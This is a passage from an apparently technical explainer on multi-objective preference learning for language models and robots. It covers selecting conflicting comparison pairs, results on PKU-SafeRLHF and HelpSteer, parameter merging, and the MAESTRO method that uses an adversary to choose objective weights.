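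Conflict pairs tend to score well under this rule because the model can't match both objectives at once. In this example, at least one gap is 0.275 or more, whatever q is.

The experiments covered three language models and three datasets with two, four and five objectives. Each method received 1,800 labels. The new method achieved the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the gain varied a lot. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which has two objectives, it scored 10.72 with the largest model, against 9.37 for random questions. On HelpSteer, which has five, it scored 69.55 against 69.46, a difference within the measurement error.

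Excluding conflict pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations. Li and colleagues had found that more conflict in the training data made results worse. The two findings are compatible, since Li and colleagues raised the share of conflict pairs across a whole dataset, while this method selects the pairs expected to be most useful for learning. Both findings are reasons to handle conflict pairs carefully, but the drop in reward is a reason against discarding them all.

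Reward models supplied the labels in place of people, so the tests don't show whether people find the chosen questions easy. The researchers also had to choose how to weight the objectives in training, and they weighted them all equally.

### Which weights to train for

A policy that accepts any weights still has limited training time, which must be divided among the weightings. Mu and colleagues draw the weights uniformly. Lee and colleagues show that the choice of weights matters when training language models. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but made the range of trade-offs collapse for humour and helpfulness. In the second case, training mostly on extreme weights restored the range. Nobody knows beforehand which weightings will be hard to learn, and they may change as the model improves.

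Some methods avoid the choice by training one model per objective and merging their parameters in the desired proportions. This takes little compute, but the merged model is not guaranteed to behave like a compromise. Adikari and colleagues tried it on the running robot. A policy one fifth of the way from the first teacher's to the second's earned 2,332 points for the first teacher and 1,485 for the second, while the policy halfway between earned only 820 and 498.

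The alternative that Lee and colleagues propose, called MAESTRO, trains a single model and lets an adversary choose the weights. The weights go into the prompt as an instruction, such as to be 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Training seeks the policy that maximizes

the lowest value, over the allowed distributions of weights, of the average weighted reward.

The adversary starts with a uniform distribution over weightings. In each round, it samples some weightings, measures the model's reward under each, and shifts the distribution towards those with below-average reward. The model then trains on weightings drawn from the new distribution.

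The tasks had up to three objectives, and on most of them MAESTRO produced the best range of trade-offs of the methods compared. The largest gains were in the regions that a fixed distribution had neglected. Training took 8.95 hours of GPU time, less than half that of the fastest alternative and about a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each weighting.

One weakness of this training objective is that a low reward doesn't always mean poor training. A car that always picks the best of the four drives scores 9 when either objective has all the weight, but only 6 when the weights are equal. The adversary would keep training it on balanced weights, where it has nothing left to learn. Regret would be a better guide, but calculating it requires knowing the best achievable score for every weighting. The adversary also selects weights on which the model performs badly, and these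 may not be weights that any user has.

Even a few overall answers could make training more efficient. The user with the range of weights gave four answers, which confine the speed weight to between 3/7 and 5/8. About four fifths of uniform training would fall outside that interval, on trade-offs this user has already ruled out. A program could instead train only within the interval, with or without an adversary, and let the user choose among the resulting policies. It would still not need an exact weight, and the user could leave the two declined comparisons unanswered.
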